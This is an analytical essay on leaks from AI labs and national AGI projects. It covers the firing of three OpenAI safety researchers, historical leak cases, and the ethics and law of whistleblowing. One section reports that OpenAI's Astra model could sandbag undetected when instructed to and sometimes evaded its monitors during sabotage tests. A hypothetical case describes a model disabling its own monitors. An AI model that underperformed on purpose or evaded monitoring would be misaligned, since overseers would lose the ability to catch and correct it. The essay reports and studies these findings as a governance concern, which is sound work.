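OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", The Standard reported. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Bloomberg they had given an outside testing group details, some of them about how OpenAI's systems are built. On 9 October the company added that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in public. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

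All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being The Information's source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, and Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the publication. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property.

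Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what it thinks the researchers shared. A company may have to reveal part of a secret to prove publicly that someone else revealed it. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't give the three a written explanation in private, if their account is accurate. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

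Balesni's edited proposal shows why secrets can be difficult to remove, even for someone who is trying. A proposal to avoid certain designs has to describe them well enough for other companies to know what to avoid. Even if he took the description from published research, a reader may guess that OpenAI is using a design because one of its employees is worried about it. The company might count that hint as a secret, even if Balesni honestly believed he had removed everything sensitive. Permission to talk to Greenblatt doesn't settle whether the text reveals a secret, unless someone at OpenAI also approved the text.

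Aschenbrenner had a similar dispute with OpenAI in 2024. The company fired him over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Companies could avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance what staff may share. Anthropic, for example, excludes "model architectures" from what its staff may tell METR. The fired researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi called clear rules on this a key early test of whether the company wanted to repair the damage.

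### What OpenAI published about Astra

OpenAI itself reported the safety problem without describing the model's design. It released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes the longer technical document, which more bluntly reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability.

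The overview also contained evidence in Astra's favour. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. So Astra was harder to monitor but, in OpenAI's own tests, less likely to misbehave seriously.

Legislators could act on this kind of information without knowing the design. On 9 September, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about reports that changes to Astra had made it "even less auditable and more prone to deception". The claim about deception fits poorly with OpenAI's results, which suggests that people can easily read too much into a short statement about consequences. Regulators may be able to see more than the public. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra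 appears to think without showing its work*, reports on monitorability are filed with the European Union's AI Office under the EU's code of practice.

Astra is a good example of a separable safety finding, but an insider would have found it harder to convince people of it. People believed OpenAI because companies rarely invent embarrassing facts about their own products. An anonymous employee who wrote the same paragraph would have needed evidence, and the most convincing evidence might have been transcripts showing how the model got past the monitors.

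It is also hard to know whether OpenAI would have been as open without the press report two days earlier. On the day of the report, a company blog post mentioned extra monitoring of Astra's reasoning but was vague about why. OpenAI had probably run most of the tests by then, since two days is very little time to run so many, but the leak may have affected how prominently it presented the results.

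The press report, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), also explains the design itself. OpenAI used a method called recurrent depth, or looped transformers, in part of the model, according to the report. An ordinary reasoning model writes each step as text, then passes that text back through all its layers to produce the next step. A looped model passes its internal results through the same block of layers several times before writing anything, so some of the reasoning never becomes text. Pachocki said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

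Knowing the design helped people argue about what rule the industry should have, since a rule against a technique is hard to propose without naming the technique. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the method and take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. But Pachocki thought monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture. If he is right, people could learn less about the problem from the design than from OpenAI's own statement about monitorability.

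The report could also have encouraged the copying that the experts feared. Published studies had already found that looped models could match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so the technique wasn't secret. But competitors learned from the report that OpenAI thought the technique good enough for its best model. This probably helped them only a little, since Pachocki had promised to share more about the architecture later.

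### Publishing findings without methods

In 2011 two research teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The natural virus rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

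The H5N1 plan failed because too many people had a good reason to see the missing details. Public health laboratories wanted to know the mutations so they could look for them in wild viruses, but the same list would help someone trying to make the virus. Nobody found a workable way to give the full papers only to deserving scientists in dozens of countries. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the American board reversed its advice, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were published by the end of June.

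The board had also received reassuring new information, including that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. So its reversal doesn't show that redaction would have failed for a more dangerous virus. Redacting the methods also couldn't hide the discovery that a virus like Fouchier's was possible, which he had already described at a conference in September 2011.

A governance leak usually avoids the problem that made the H5N1 plan fail, because voters don't need to repeat an experiment to learn whether a director ignored a warning. An insider who wants outside scientists to check a suppressed test result would face that problem in full.

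In 1979 the US government tried to stop The Progressive, a small American political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked this out from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories. He wanted to show that anyone could discover the supposed secret and that secrecy mainly kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government objected to about a fifth of the text and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and in March a federal judge blocked publication, remarking that he saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details for an informed debate.

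The judge was right about most debates over nuclear policy. An article on the cost of the weapons or on accidents at the factories could have left out the design without losing anything. But Morland was arguing that an outsider could discover the secret, and without the design as proof, readers would have had only his word.

The government's efforts to protect the secret also helped reveal it. The government first confirmed that Morland's guesses were right when it went to court to suppress them. The publicity drew in other amateurs, including Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who described the bomb's design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and The Progressive published the article in its November issue.

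## Whether leakers and publishers would keep to the distinction

A leaker who wants to expose misconduct without giving away technology has to withhold some material, and so does everyone who handles the documents afterwards. Leakers and publishers handled this very differently in three large American leaks.

### Three leaks compared

| | Pentagon Papers (1971) | Manning's files (2010–11) | Vault 7 (2017) |
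|---|---|---|---|
| What the leaker took | A 7,000-page secret history of the Vietnam War | More than 700,000 military and diplomatic records | At least 180 gigabytes of CIA files, many about hacking tools |
| Who selected | Daniel Ellsberg, then newspaper editors | WikiLeaks and several newspapers | WikiLeaks |
| What they held back | The volumes on diplomacy | About 15,000 war logs, and names in many diplomatic cables | Names and, at first, working code |
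| What got out anyway | Copies that Ellsberg hadn't agreed to | Every cable, with the names | Source code for some of the tools |

Ellsberg was unusually well placed to choose what to leak, because he had helped write the Pentagon Papers. The study filled 47 volumes, with 3,000 pages of history and 4,000 pages of government documents, and only 15 copies existed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 1969 he began copying one that belonged to his employer, the RAND Corporation. He went to Congress first, according to The Intercept's *How Neil Sheehan Really Got the Pentagon Papers* (2023), because he thought hearings would have more effect than newspaper stories and carry less risk of prosecution. He gave Senator William Fulbright the sections on diplomacy, but later refused to give them to Neil Sheehan of the New York Times because he thought they were too sensitive for a newspaper.

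Ellsberg's selection of which pages to share held, but he had much less control over the pages he did share, because he relied on promises that others broke. In August 1970 he let researchers at the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, use about 1,000 of them as background for a book. The researchers passed a copy to Sheehan without telling Ellsberg, because one of them thought Ellsberg was being too slow. Sheehan promised Ellsberg that he wouldn't copy the documents, then copied them in secret. Ellsberg found out only one day before the first story that the Times was about to publish.

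Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, leaked files with almost no selection. Some pointed to possible wrongdoing, such as a video of an American helicopter crew killing civilians in Baghdad, but she couldn't have read most of the rest. At her court-martial she said she had first tried the Washington Post and the New York Times, without success. She then sent the files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents.

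WikiLeaks held back about 15,000 of the 91,000 Afghan war logs, but the ones it published still named Afghans who had helped American forces. It was more careful at first with the 251,287 diplomatic cables, which newspapers including the New York Times and The Guardian helped it select and redact. But in February 2011 a book by two Guardian journalists printed the password to an encrypted file of all the cables. The Guardian said it had thought the password was temporary, but copies of the file were already circulating online. By late August people had worked out that the password opened the file, and WikiLeaks then published every cable unredacted. Its newspaper partners condemned the decision.

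The harm from Manning's leak is disputed. An Ethiopian journalist fled his country in September 2011 after officials questioned him about a cable that named him. But at Manning's sentencing in 2013, the general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage could not identify anyone the Taliban had killed because the war logs named them.

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a set of CIA documents leaked by Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had built hacking tools for the agency. WikiLeaks said its source wanted a public debate about the democratic control of cyberweapons, but prosecutors said he wanted revenge after a quarrel at work. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he is serving 40 years, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

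WikiLeaks promised not to distribute working weapons and offered to help companies repair the flaws. But within weeks it published the source code of a tool that disguised the origin of CIA malware, and in November it released the code of Hive, a system for controlling hacked computers. Security researchers later found malware adapted from Hive. Even the documents without code were useful to attackers. The networking company Cisco read them and found a serious flaw in more than 300 models of its switches, and it took about two months to repair the flaw.

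These three cases aren't a fair sample, because huge leaks attract the most attention. Snowden left most of the selection to journalists, with mixed results. But few people in a compartmentalized AGI project would know all the files they could copy well enough to choose safely among them, so in that respect an engineer there would probably resemble Manning or Schulte more than Ellsberg.

### The least cautious insider

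Even if nearly every insider would be careful, one careless person could undo the others' restraint. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general form of this problem, in which any member of a well-meaning group can act alone. Each member estimates, with some random error, whether the act would do good. If the act would in fact do harm, the person most likely to go ahead is the one who most overestimates its value. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody will overestimate the value enough to act.

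Suppose every insider in an AGI project could release a file of training methods, and doing so would cause more harm than good. If each of n insiders has a probability p of wrongly concluding the opposite and releasing the file, the probability that at least one of them does so has the same form as the yearly exposure rate in Grimes's formula:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each insider independently has a 1% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 39% with 50 insiders and 87% with 200. For the risk to stay at 39% with 200 insiders, each would have to be about four times less likely to make it.

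The formula assumes that the insiders judge independently, which colleagues rarely do. If the 50 insiders worked in five teams of ten and each team always agreed, there would be only five independent judgements, and the risk would fall to about 5%. But shared information can also raise the risk. If all 50 read the same misleading memo about the director, p might rise for everyone at once.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become more reluctant to act alone, for instance by imagining how everyone else who could act would vote. In one version of their model, two people do best if each acts only when the estimated benefit exceeds about half the typical error in such estimates. With four people, the estimated benefit should exceed the full typical error. An insider who wants to release something that 50 colleagues have also seen should therefore ask why none of them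 has released it. But their silence is weak evidence that they think release would be harmful, because they may just be afraid of prison.

Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is the obvious objection to this advice. Most of the people who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against it, yet many Americans now think he was right. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that the imaginary vote could include outsiders affected by the decision. They also concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, if other pressures made people too obedient. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses this concession to argue against the whole principle.

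Secrecy can produce the same bias in reverse. Suppose a safety warning can be published only if five officials all agree, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing. The probability that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A classified project gives many people the power to block a disclosure and threatens anyone who makes one without permission, so it could easily have too few leaks about governance and still risk a disastrous technical one. The curse is a stronger argument for caution about technical files, because nobody can take back a released insight, however careful other insiders are.

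### The leaks that governments tolerate

Officials already observe some unwritten limits on leaking. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) used government records and interviews with journalists and American officials to explain why harsh secrecy laws led to so few prosecutions. He counted about a dozen cases over leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act, most of them under President Obama. Prosecutors have brought more since.

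The usual explanation for why the government rarely prosecutes leakers was that they are hard to catch and to convict without revealing more secrets. Pozen thinks this is only part of the reason. Senior officials use leaks to explain policies, test ideas and influence one another. If the government punished every unauthorized leak, reporters would know that any unpunished leak had been officially approved, and would trust it less. A president who tolerates some leaks can also deny having authorized a particular disclosure.

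Pozen argues that this tolerance extends to senior officials, as long as their disclosures don't cause serious trouble, but not to junior employees. Two later cases fit this description. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, gave his biographer notebooks that contained highly classified information, and in 2015 he received two years' probation and a fine. In 2018 Reality Winner, a contractor who had sent reporters one NSA report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems, received more than five years in prison. An engineer who leaked a memo from an AGI project would be much more like Winner.

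Pozen's interviewees also described limits on what officials should leak. Even officials who habitually leaked thought it was wrong to reveal intelligence sources and methods, above all the name of an undercover agent, and some thought the same of detailed operational plans. They also judged a leak more harshly if the leaker sold the information. Manning's disclosure broke with this code because she hardly discriminated among the hundreds of thousands of documents she leaked. By contrast, prosecutors never charged Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who told the New York Times about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. Pozen infers that the government will tend not to prosecute people for exposing conduct that many believe is illegal.

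Officials might come to treat weights and training techniques as they treat the names of agents. That would discourage technical leaks, but the same code could also discourage useful ones. According to Pozen, officials who speak anonymously almost never criticize the president directly, and a leak about who overruled a safety warning in a national AGI project could well be a criticism of the president. The code also developed among people who deal with reporters for years, and a researcher who recently joined the government from an AI lab might never have learned it.

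Harsher enforcement could make leaks more destructive. Pozen suggests that officials restrain themselves when they feel trusted with secrets, and that a crackdown could weaken their loyalty to the unwritten rules. He calls this speculative. Some of his evidence comes from experiments in which a mild threat was better than a severe one at putting children off a forbidden toy, and adults with security clearances may react differently.

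Sagar (2013), a political theorist replying to Pozen in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, gives more weight than Pozen does to the legal, technological and political obstacles that stop governments from preventing leaks. If Sagar is right, a government that could closely watch every employee of an AGI project would probably stop tolerating leaks, including careful ones. On Pozen's account, it might still allow some leaks, but mostly those that served the people at the top.

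### Why care doesn't pay

Most leak prosecutions rest on the Espionage Act, as the American Constitution Society (2017) noted, and the Act allows no public-interest defence. Someone who removes every technical detail from a memo before leaking it can face the same charge as someone who publishes the memo and the design together. A careless leaker can still be punished more heavily, because prosecutors can add counts for more documents and judges can consider the harm at sentencing. But Winner's sentence for leaking a single report suggests that a small leak may not bring much leniency.

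Careful editing also has drawbacks for the leaker. An edited document is less convincing, as the problem of proof in the previous section suggests, and editing delays a disclosure that may be urgent. A frightened engineer may send a newspaper the whole folder and hope that the editors will decide what to publish.

Editors can recognize an agent's name, but few could tell which line of a training log would save a rival six months of work. They also make ordinary mistakes. In 2014 the New York Times published a Snowden document whose redactions failed to hide an NSA employee's name. The paper could ask an outside AI researcher to check a file, but each person it consulted would also learn the secret. It could ask the government, as it did before publishing many of Manning's cables, but the project's director might call an embarrassing fact dangerous.

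*No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2018) gives a wartime example of how much a harmless-looking story can reveal. In 1942 the Chicago Tribune reported that the US Navy had known details of Japan's battle plans. The article didn't mention that the Americans had broken Japan's naval code, but a Japanese officer who read it could have guessed that they had, although Japan apparently never noticed.

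A newsroom that held an unedited technical file from an AGI project would also attract spies, who might steal the file even if the newspaper decided not to publish it. In January 2013 the New York Times disclosed that hackers, whom its security consultants linked to China, had been inside its network for four months and had obtained every employee's password. They were apparently looking for a reporter's sources.

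Competition between publishers makes restraint harder to maintain. When a court stopped the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, Ellsberg turned to the Washington Post, and seventeen other newspapers had them within two weeks, according to UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?*. That was good for public debate, because no single court order could end it. If the leaked file contained algorithmic insights, the same rivalry would mean that all nineteen newsrooms had to protect it, and the least cautious one would decide how much became public. If all nineteen turned the leaker away, he or she could still post the file online.

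Walzer holds the leaker partly responsible for this and thinks leakers should give documents only to recipients they have good reason to trust. He favors newspapers with a long record of public service over WikiLeaks. That is sensible advice, but Manning says she tried two such newspapers first. Reputable publishers that want leakers to choose them have to respond when leakers contact them.

### Rules that could reward care

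A public-interest defence could give leakers a reason to edit what they release. Boot argues that nobody has a right to leak classified information, but that a court should be able to find a particular leak justified if, among other conditions, the leaker removed anything not strictly needed to show the wrongdoing. Someone who exposed grave wrongdoing but met only some of the other conditions could receive a lighter sentence instead of an acquittal. So a leaker who had already copied too much would still have a reason not to release the unneeded material.

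Leakers can't know in advance whether such a defence will work. The jury might have to weigh a harm that the government describes only in secret, and a leaker might expect the jury to side with the government. If few leakers expected the defence to succeed, it would do little to change their behaviour, though it might still help careful leakers in court.

The Tshwane Principles could make the result easier to predict. Twenty-two organizations and academic centres published them in 2013 as a guide to balancing national security with the public's right to information. They list kinds of wrongdoing whose disclosure the law should protect, including crimes, human rights violations, corruption and dangers to public health and safety. Under the principles, the leaker should reveal only as much as is reasonably necessary. For leaks outside this protection, Principle 43(a), which Boot quotes, calls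 for a defence whenever the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy.

Because these categories include dangers to public safety, they could cover the conduct of a director who rushed a dangerous model into service without breaking any law. Canada's defence would not, because it requires a crime. The Principles also allow states to keep the capabilities of weapons systems secret, and a government could easily extend this to weights and training methods. But the Principles don't bind any country, and they don't resolve what to do with a test log that is both evidence of danger and a guide to reproducing it.

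Graded penalties would help with part of this problem. Walzer thinks a leaker's punishment should be milder when the conduct they exposed was worse. A legislature could also grade by content, with a short maximum sentence for leaking a decision memo and a long one for leaking weights. American law already has separate offences for disclosing codes, nuclear weapons data and the identities of covert agents, so lawmakers can write rules of this kind. *Outlawing Leaks*, an essay on how to draft a new secrecy statute, discusses what information such a law should protect and how much a leaker's intent should matter.

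In most cases, Sagar wants the public to examine whether a whistleblower acted in good faith. Forrester (2013), in *When states keep secrets, who decides which ones are worth keeping?*, objects that what people uncover matters more than their character. She has the better argument for keeping technology out of leaks, because a leaker's motive doesn't determine whether the leak is dangerous. A sincere engineer can still publish a dangerous method. A standard based on content would also be easier for a leaker to understand beforehand, although mixed documents would still be difficult to judge.

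Expert review before publication has worked best where authors need the publisher. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information after some people thought two studies could help makers of biological weapons. Most scientists want a respected journal to publish their work, so they have a reason to accept its decision. A leaker has no career to build from the disclosure and can take the material to another publisher.

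In Britain, a committee of officials and journalists, now called the Defence and Security Media Advisory Committee, advises editors on what might damage national security, but editors are free to ignore the advice. The Guardian published its first Snowden stories without consulting the committee. A similar committee for AGI leaks would need reviewers who understood the technology, could lawfully read the documents and would not pass everything to the project's director. It would probably reduce honest mistakes by careful editors and have little effect on anyone else.

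### The norm for software flaws

Coordinated disclosure, the computer security practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it later, is roughly the kind of norm an AGI leaker would need. It grew out of a long dispute in which companies ignored private reports and frustrated researchers posted the flaws on public mailing lists.

Deadlines made the compromise work. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, normally publishes after 45 days. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, gives companies 90 days. Between 2019 and 2021 it reported 376 flaws under this deadline, and the companies repaired 351 of them. The average repair in 2021 took 52 days, down from about 80 three years earlier. The norm has never been universal, since some people sell flaws to governments or criminals instead.

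Coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities depends first on the secret becoming harmless once users have installed the repair. No repair can make an algorithmic insight harmless. Waiting 90 days might make the insight slightly less valuable, and model weights could stay dangerous for years.

The company must also believe that the researcher will publish if it does nothing. An insider in a classified project can't easily make that threat. Pozen found that officials strongly disapprove of anyone who openly threatens to leak, and investigators would also know whom to suspect. Without a believable deadline, a director can keep promising to deal with the problem.

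Security researchers have something to lose if they break the norm. They work under their own names, report flaws year after year and can earn both money and a reputation. They also face less legal risk since 2022, when the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer crime statute. By contrast, no company would hire an AGI leaker for redacting well. The leaker would probably act only once, perhaps anonymously, and commit a crime even if every redaction was perfect.

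Finally, other people can check a researcher's claim by testing the software, and a coordinator can step in if the two sides disagree, but almost nobody outside a classified project could test its model. The nearest substitute would be an independent body with access to the evidence, like the board that reviewed the NSA's phone records program.

A government could supply several of these missing conditions by creating such a body, giving it a deadline for answering complaints and promising leniency to people who followed the rules. But it could not make an algorithmic insight expire. A norm of careful disclosure might therefore become fairly stable for security flaws and ignored warnings, but for the project's most valuable techniques it would always depend on the restraint of every person who knew them.

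## When breaking secrecy can be justified, and what lawful channels offer instead

An insider who removes every technical secret from a memo still breaks the law by giving it to a reporter. Delmas, Boot, Sagar and Walzer have each tried to work out when leaking could be right. All four accept that governments need some secrets and that an insider may sometimes reveal one. They disagree about what a leak has to expose to be justified and what the leaker owes the public afterwards.

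| | What the leak must expose | Lawful attempts first? | Anonymity | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delmas | Serious wrongdoing, or a policy the public ought to debate | Usually, unless useless | Acceptable | The leaker needn't accept it |
| Boot | Grave wrongdoing, including secret pursuit of a major disputed policy | Yes, unless futile, dangerous or too slow | Not discussed | None, or less, if the leak was justified |
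| Sagar | An abuse of authority, on clear and convincing evidence | Yes | Only for gross wrongdoing | Leaking stays illegal |
| Walzer | Illegal or immoral conduct, or an operation that citizens would have rejected | Yes, with a superior | Not if it is to count as civil disobedience | The leaker should accept it |

### The reasons behind the conditions

Delmas compares an illegal leak with vigilantism. A vigilante does a job that belongs to the police, and a leaker crosses the state's boundary around its secrets to challenge how officials use their power. Delmas thinks this is wrong in a broadly democratic country unless something outweighs it, such as the public's ignorance of a policy it ought to be debating. The leaker must also take serious precautions against harm, by editing the documents and choosing carefully who receives them. These conditions normally apply, but Delmas doesn't present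 them as a complete test. For example, she thinks Manning's inadequate precautions count against the leak but don't necessarily make it unjustified.

She also thinks misguided leakers pose almost no risk as long as they try lawful routes and take precautions. That is too hopeful for an AGI project, because an engineer could take every precaution they know of and still miss a line in a document that helps a rival.

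Boot has a similar test but adds a useful idea, procedural wrongdoing. A government commits it by secretly carrying out a major policy on which reasonable people disagree, even if the policy is legal, because the secrecy prevents them from debating it. For Boot, a leak can be justified only if it reveals grave wrongdoing, procedural or otherwise, however carefully it is edited.

Boot rejects the popular view that leakers are exercising an individual right, such as freedom of speech. A right normally protects a choice whether or not it is a good one, as when someone votes for a bad candidate. Courts and scholars who defend leakers instead weigh the public's interest in disclosure against its interest in secrecy, and the leaker's supposed right makes no difference to the result. A legal right to leak would also be a legal right to break the law, which Boot thinks makes no sense.

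Boot then considers a moral right to leak, like the right some philosophers claim for civil disobedience. Such a right would have to cover sincere but mistaken leaks as well as wise ones. A mistaken protester usually does limited damage because somebody else still has to change the law, but a leak ends the secrecy immediately. Boot would therefore keep leaking illegal and let a court decide whether a particular leak was justified. The argument against a right to leak is especially strong for an AGI project, where a mistaken leak might release a training method.

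Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks* sets five conditions for a justified leak, which Aftergood (2014) quotes in a review of the same name. The leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, and be as limited as possible, and the leaker must act publicly. Noden (2016), in *Politics*, says Sagar also requires "the least drastic means" of drawing attention to the abuse. According to the Claremont Review of Books, this means trying every route inside the government before going to the press.

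Sagar distrusts anonymous leaks because the public can't tell whose interests they serve. An official who lost an argument about the project's budget might leak a safety memo to embarrass the winner. But Sagar makes an exception for gross wrongdoing, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, because fewer officials would come forward if they had to give their names. He calls his conclusion "bitter medicine" because officials in a country that relies on leaks will try to sway the public with leaks and counterleaks.

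Two reviewers applied Sagar's conditions to Snowden and reached opposite verdicts. Aftergood thought Snowden appeared to meet most, if not all, of them. The Claremont reviewer thought he met only one, by giving his name. Much of their disagreement was about how much harm Snowden had done and how much material he had needed to take, so agreeing on a test doesn't settle a case when the relevant facts are secret. Another review, *Live and Let Leak* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2014), called Sagar's recommendations too impractical and restrictive.

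Walzer considers whistleblowing a moral risk. If an operation is clearly illegal or monstrously immoral, an employee should break the promise of secrecy. In less obvious cases, the whistleblower bets that fellow citizens will later agree that they should have known about the operation and would have rejected it. A sincere conscience isn't enough, because the decision affects many other people. Whistleblowing counts as civil disobedience only if the whistleblower first tries to persuade a superior, then acts in person and in public and accepts legal punishment. Walzer thinks the fear of punishment makes people consider carefully what they are doing.

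His test depends on what citizens can find out afterwards. Sagar (2013) points out in *Creaky Leviathan* that secrecy often prevents a full account of the harm a leak has done. Citizens might therefore approve of a leak because they see the scandal and never learn about the damage, or condemn one because officials exaggerate damage that nobody can check.

### A decision that belongs to someone else

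All four writers take seriously the objection that a leaker makes a decision that belongs to elected institutions. Voters choose representatives, those representatives and their appointees decide what stays secret, and the leaker overrules them without anyone's consent. Sagar calls this a form of "usurpation". Walzer adds that officials have analysts who advise them and colleagues who watch what they do, whereas a whistleblower usually decides alone, and the public can't know how carefully.

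The objection is strongest when the legislature knows what it has agreed to keep secret. Suppose Congress debates an AGI project in closed session, funds it, and receives honest reports on its safety tests. An engineer who then publishes those reports overrules several hundred elected officials. If the president instead pays for the project from a vaguely labelled fund and tells nobody in Congress, the engineer overrules only the president and the president's appointees.

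This considerably weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Voters elect the president too, and presidents have wide authority over national security secrets. American law also lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight leaders of Congress, who may be unable to consult anyone about what they hear. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Sagar doubts that a small group of fully informed legislators would solve the problem, because the public couldn't see how they behaved either.

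The objection is also weaker when a director lies to the oversight committee, because the committee has agreed only to the project described to it. If the director reports that a model passed safety tests that it failed, no elected body has agreed to run that model.

But an engineer who wants to restore Congress's control over a project can often do so by telling a congressional committee, without informing foreign governments. A lack of congressional control is therefore a better reason to go to a committee than to a newspaper, unless the committee has already refused to act or is helping to hide the problem.

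This is no reason to publish weights or training methods. If Congress had known about the project, it would almost certainly have wanted to keep those secret, though it might well have wanted to know about the failed test.

### Three cases

The first case is a concealed safety failure. Tests show that a model disables its own monitors, but the director tells the oversight committee that the model passed, then deploys it. Leaking a memo that proves the lie would meet Delmas's and Boot's conditions on wrongdoing, and probably Sagar's, since lying to Congress is a clear abuse of authority. If the model is already running, Boot would also let the leaker skip the internal routes, because he makes an exception for an imminent risk to life, health or safety.

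The case for leaking is much weaker if the director told the committee the truth and judged the risk acceptable. An engineer might call that reckless, but the Claremont Review of Books stresses that Sagar distinguishes disagreement over policy from an accusation of illegality. Sagar's standard of evidence would also be hard to meet, since the director has seen results from compartments the engineer can't access.

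Leaking is easiest to justify in principle when it would expose a plot to seize power unlawfully. If the project's director is building a secret loyalty into military AI systems, the objection from democratic authority favors leaking, because the leaker is protecting elected institutions from someone trying to replace them. Delmas and Sagar would both accept an anonymous leak in this case. Reporting the plot internally could be disastrous, because the complaint might reach the plotters.

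The early signs of a plot can look innocent, so an insider who waits for clear and convincing proof may wait until nobody can stop it. An insider could reasonably act on weaker evidence when privately warning a judge or a congressional committee than when making a public accusation, because a mistaken private warning does less harm. Walzer's appeal to later judgement is also unreliable here, because citizens may no longer be free to judge a plot that succeeds, and many may doubt that there was a plot if a leak stops it early.

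Sagar's conditions rule out a leak by an insider whose only objection is that the project is moving too fast. The insider may believe that AGI should arrive in ten years instead of three, but the director has broken no law, hidden no test results and misled nobody.

Delmas and Boot might allow a leak if the public didn't know that the project existed. A government secretly trying to build AGI in three years would closely fit Boot's description of procedural wrongdoing, because it would be pursuing a policy of enormous magnitude on which reasonable people disagree. A leaker could then reveal that the project existed and roughly how soon it expected to finish, though even this might make a rival race harder. If the legislature had already debated the timetable in public and approved it, the insider would simply have lost the argument. The insider could still resign and criticize the policy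 without using classified information, although people who have held clearances normally have to submit what they write about their work for official review.

### Reporting an urgent concern

Three of the four accounts require leakers to try lawful channels first in most cases, and Delmas's is only slightly looser. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who covered the Snowden documents for the Guardian, suggests that most whistleblowers meet this condition anyway. In the journalist's experience, they usually raise a concern informally more than once, and almost all try an official channel before approaching the press or legislators.

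For American intelligence employees and contractors, the main route to Congress comes from the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 and later laws. It works like this:

1. The insider takes the complaint to an inspector general, either their own agency's or the one who covers the whole intelligence community. It must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, or a false statement to Congress. The definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy.
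2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency's head or to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees and may add comments.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible or doesn't pass it on accurately, the insider may contact the committees directly. The insider must first give notice through the inspector general and get the agency head's or director's instructions on how to do this securely.

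The executive branch can interfere at almost every step. The president can remove an inspector general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night. Government lawyers can argue that a complaint doesn't fit the definition of an urgent concern. The official who receives the complaint can miss the seven-day deadline or be slow to issue instructions, and the insider can't ask a court to review what that official does.

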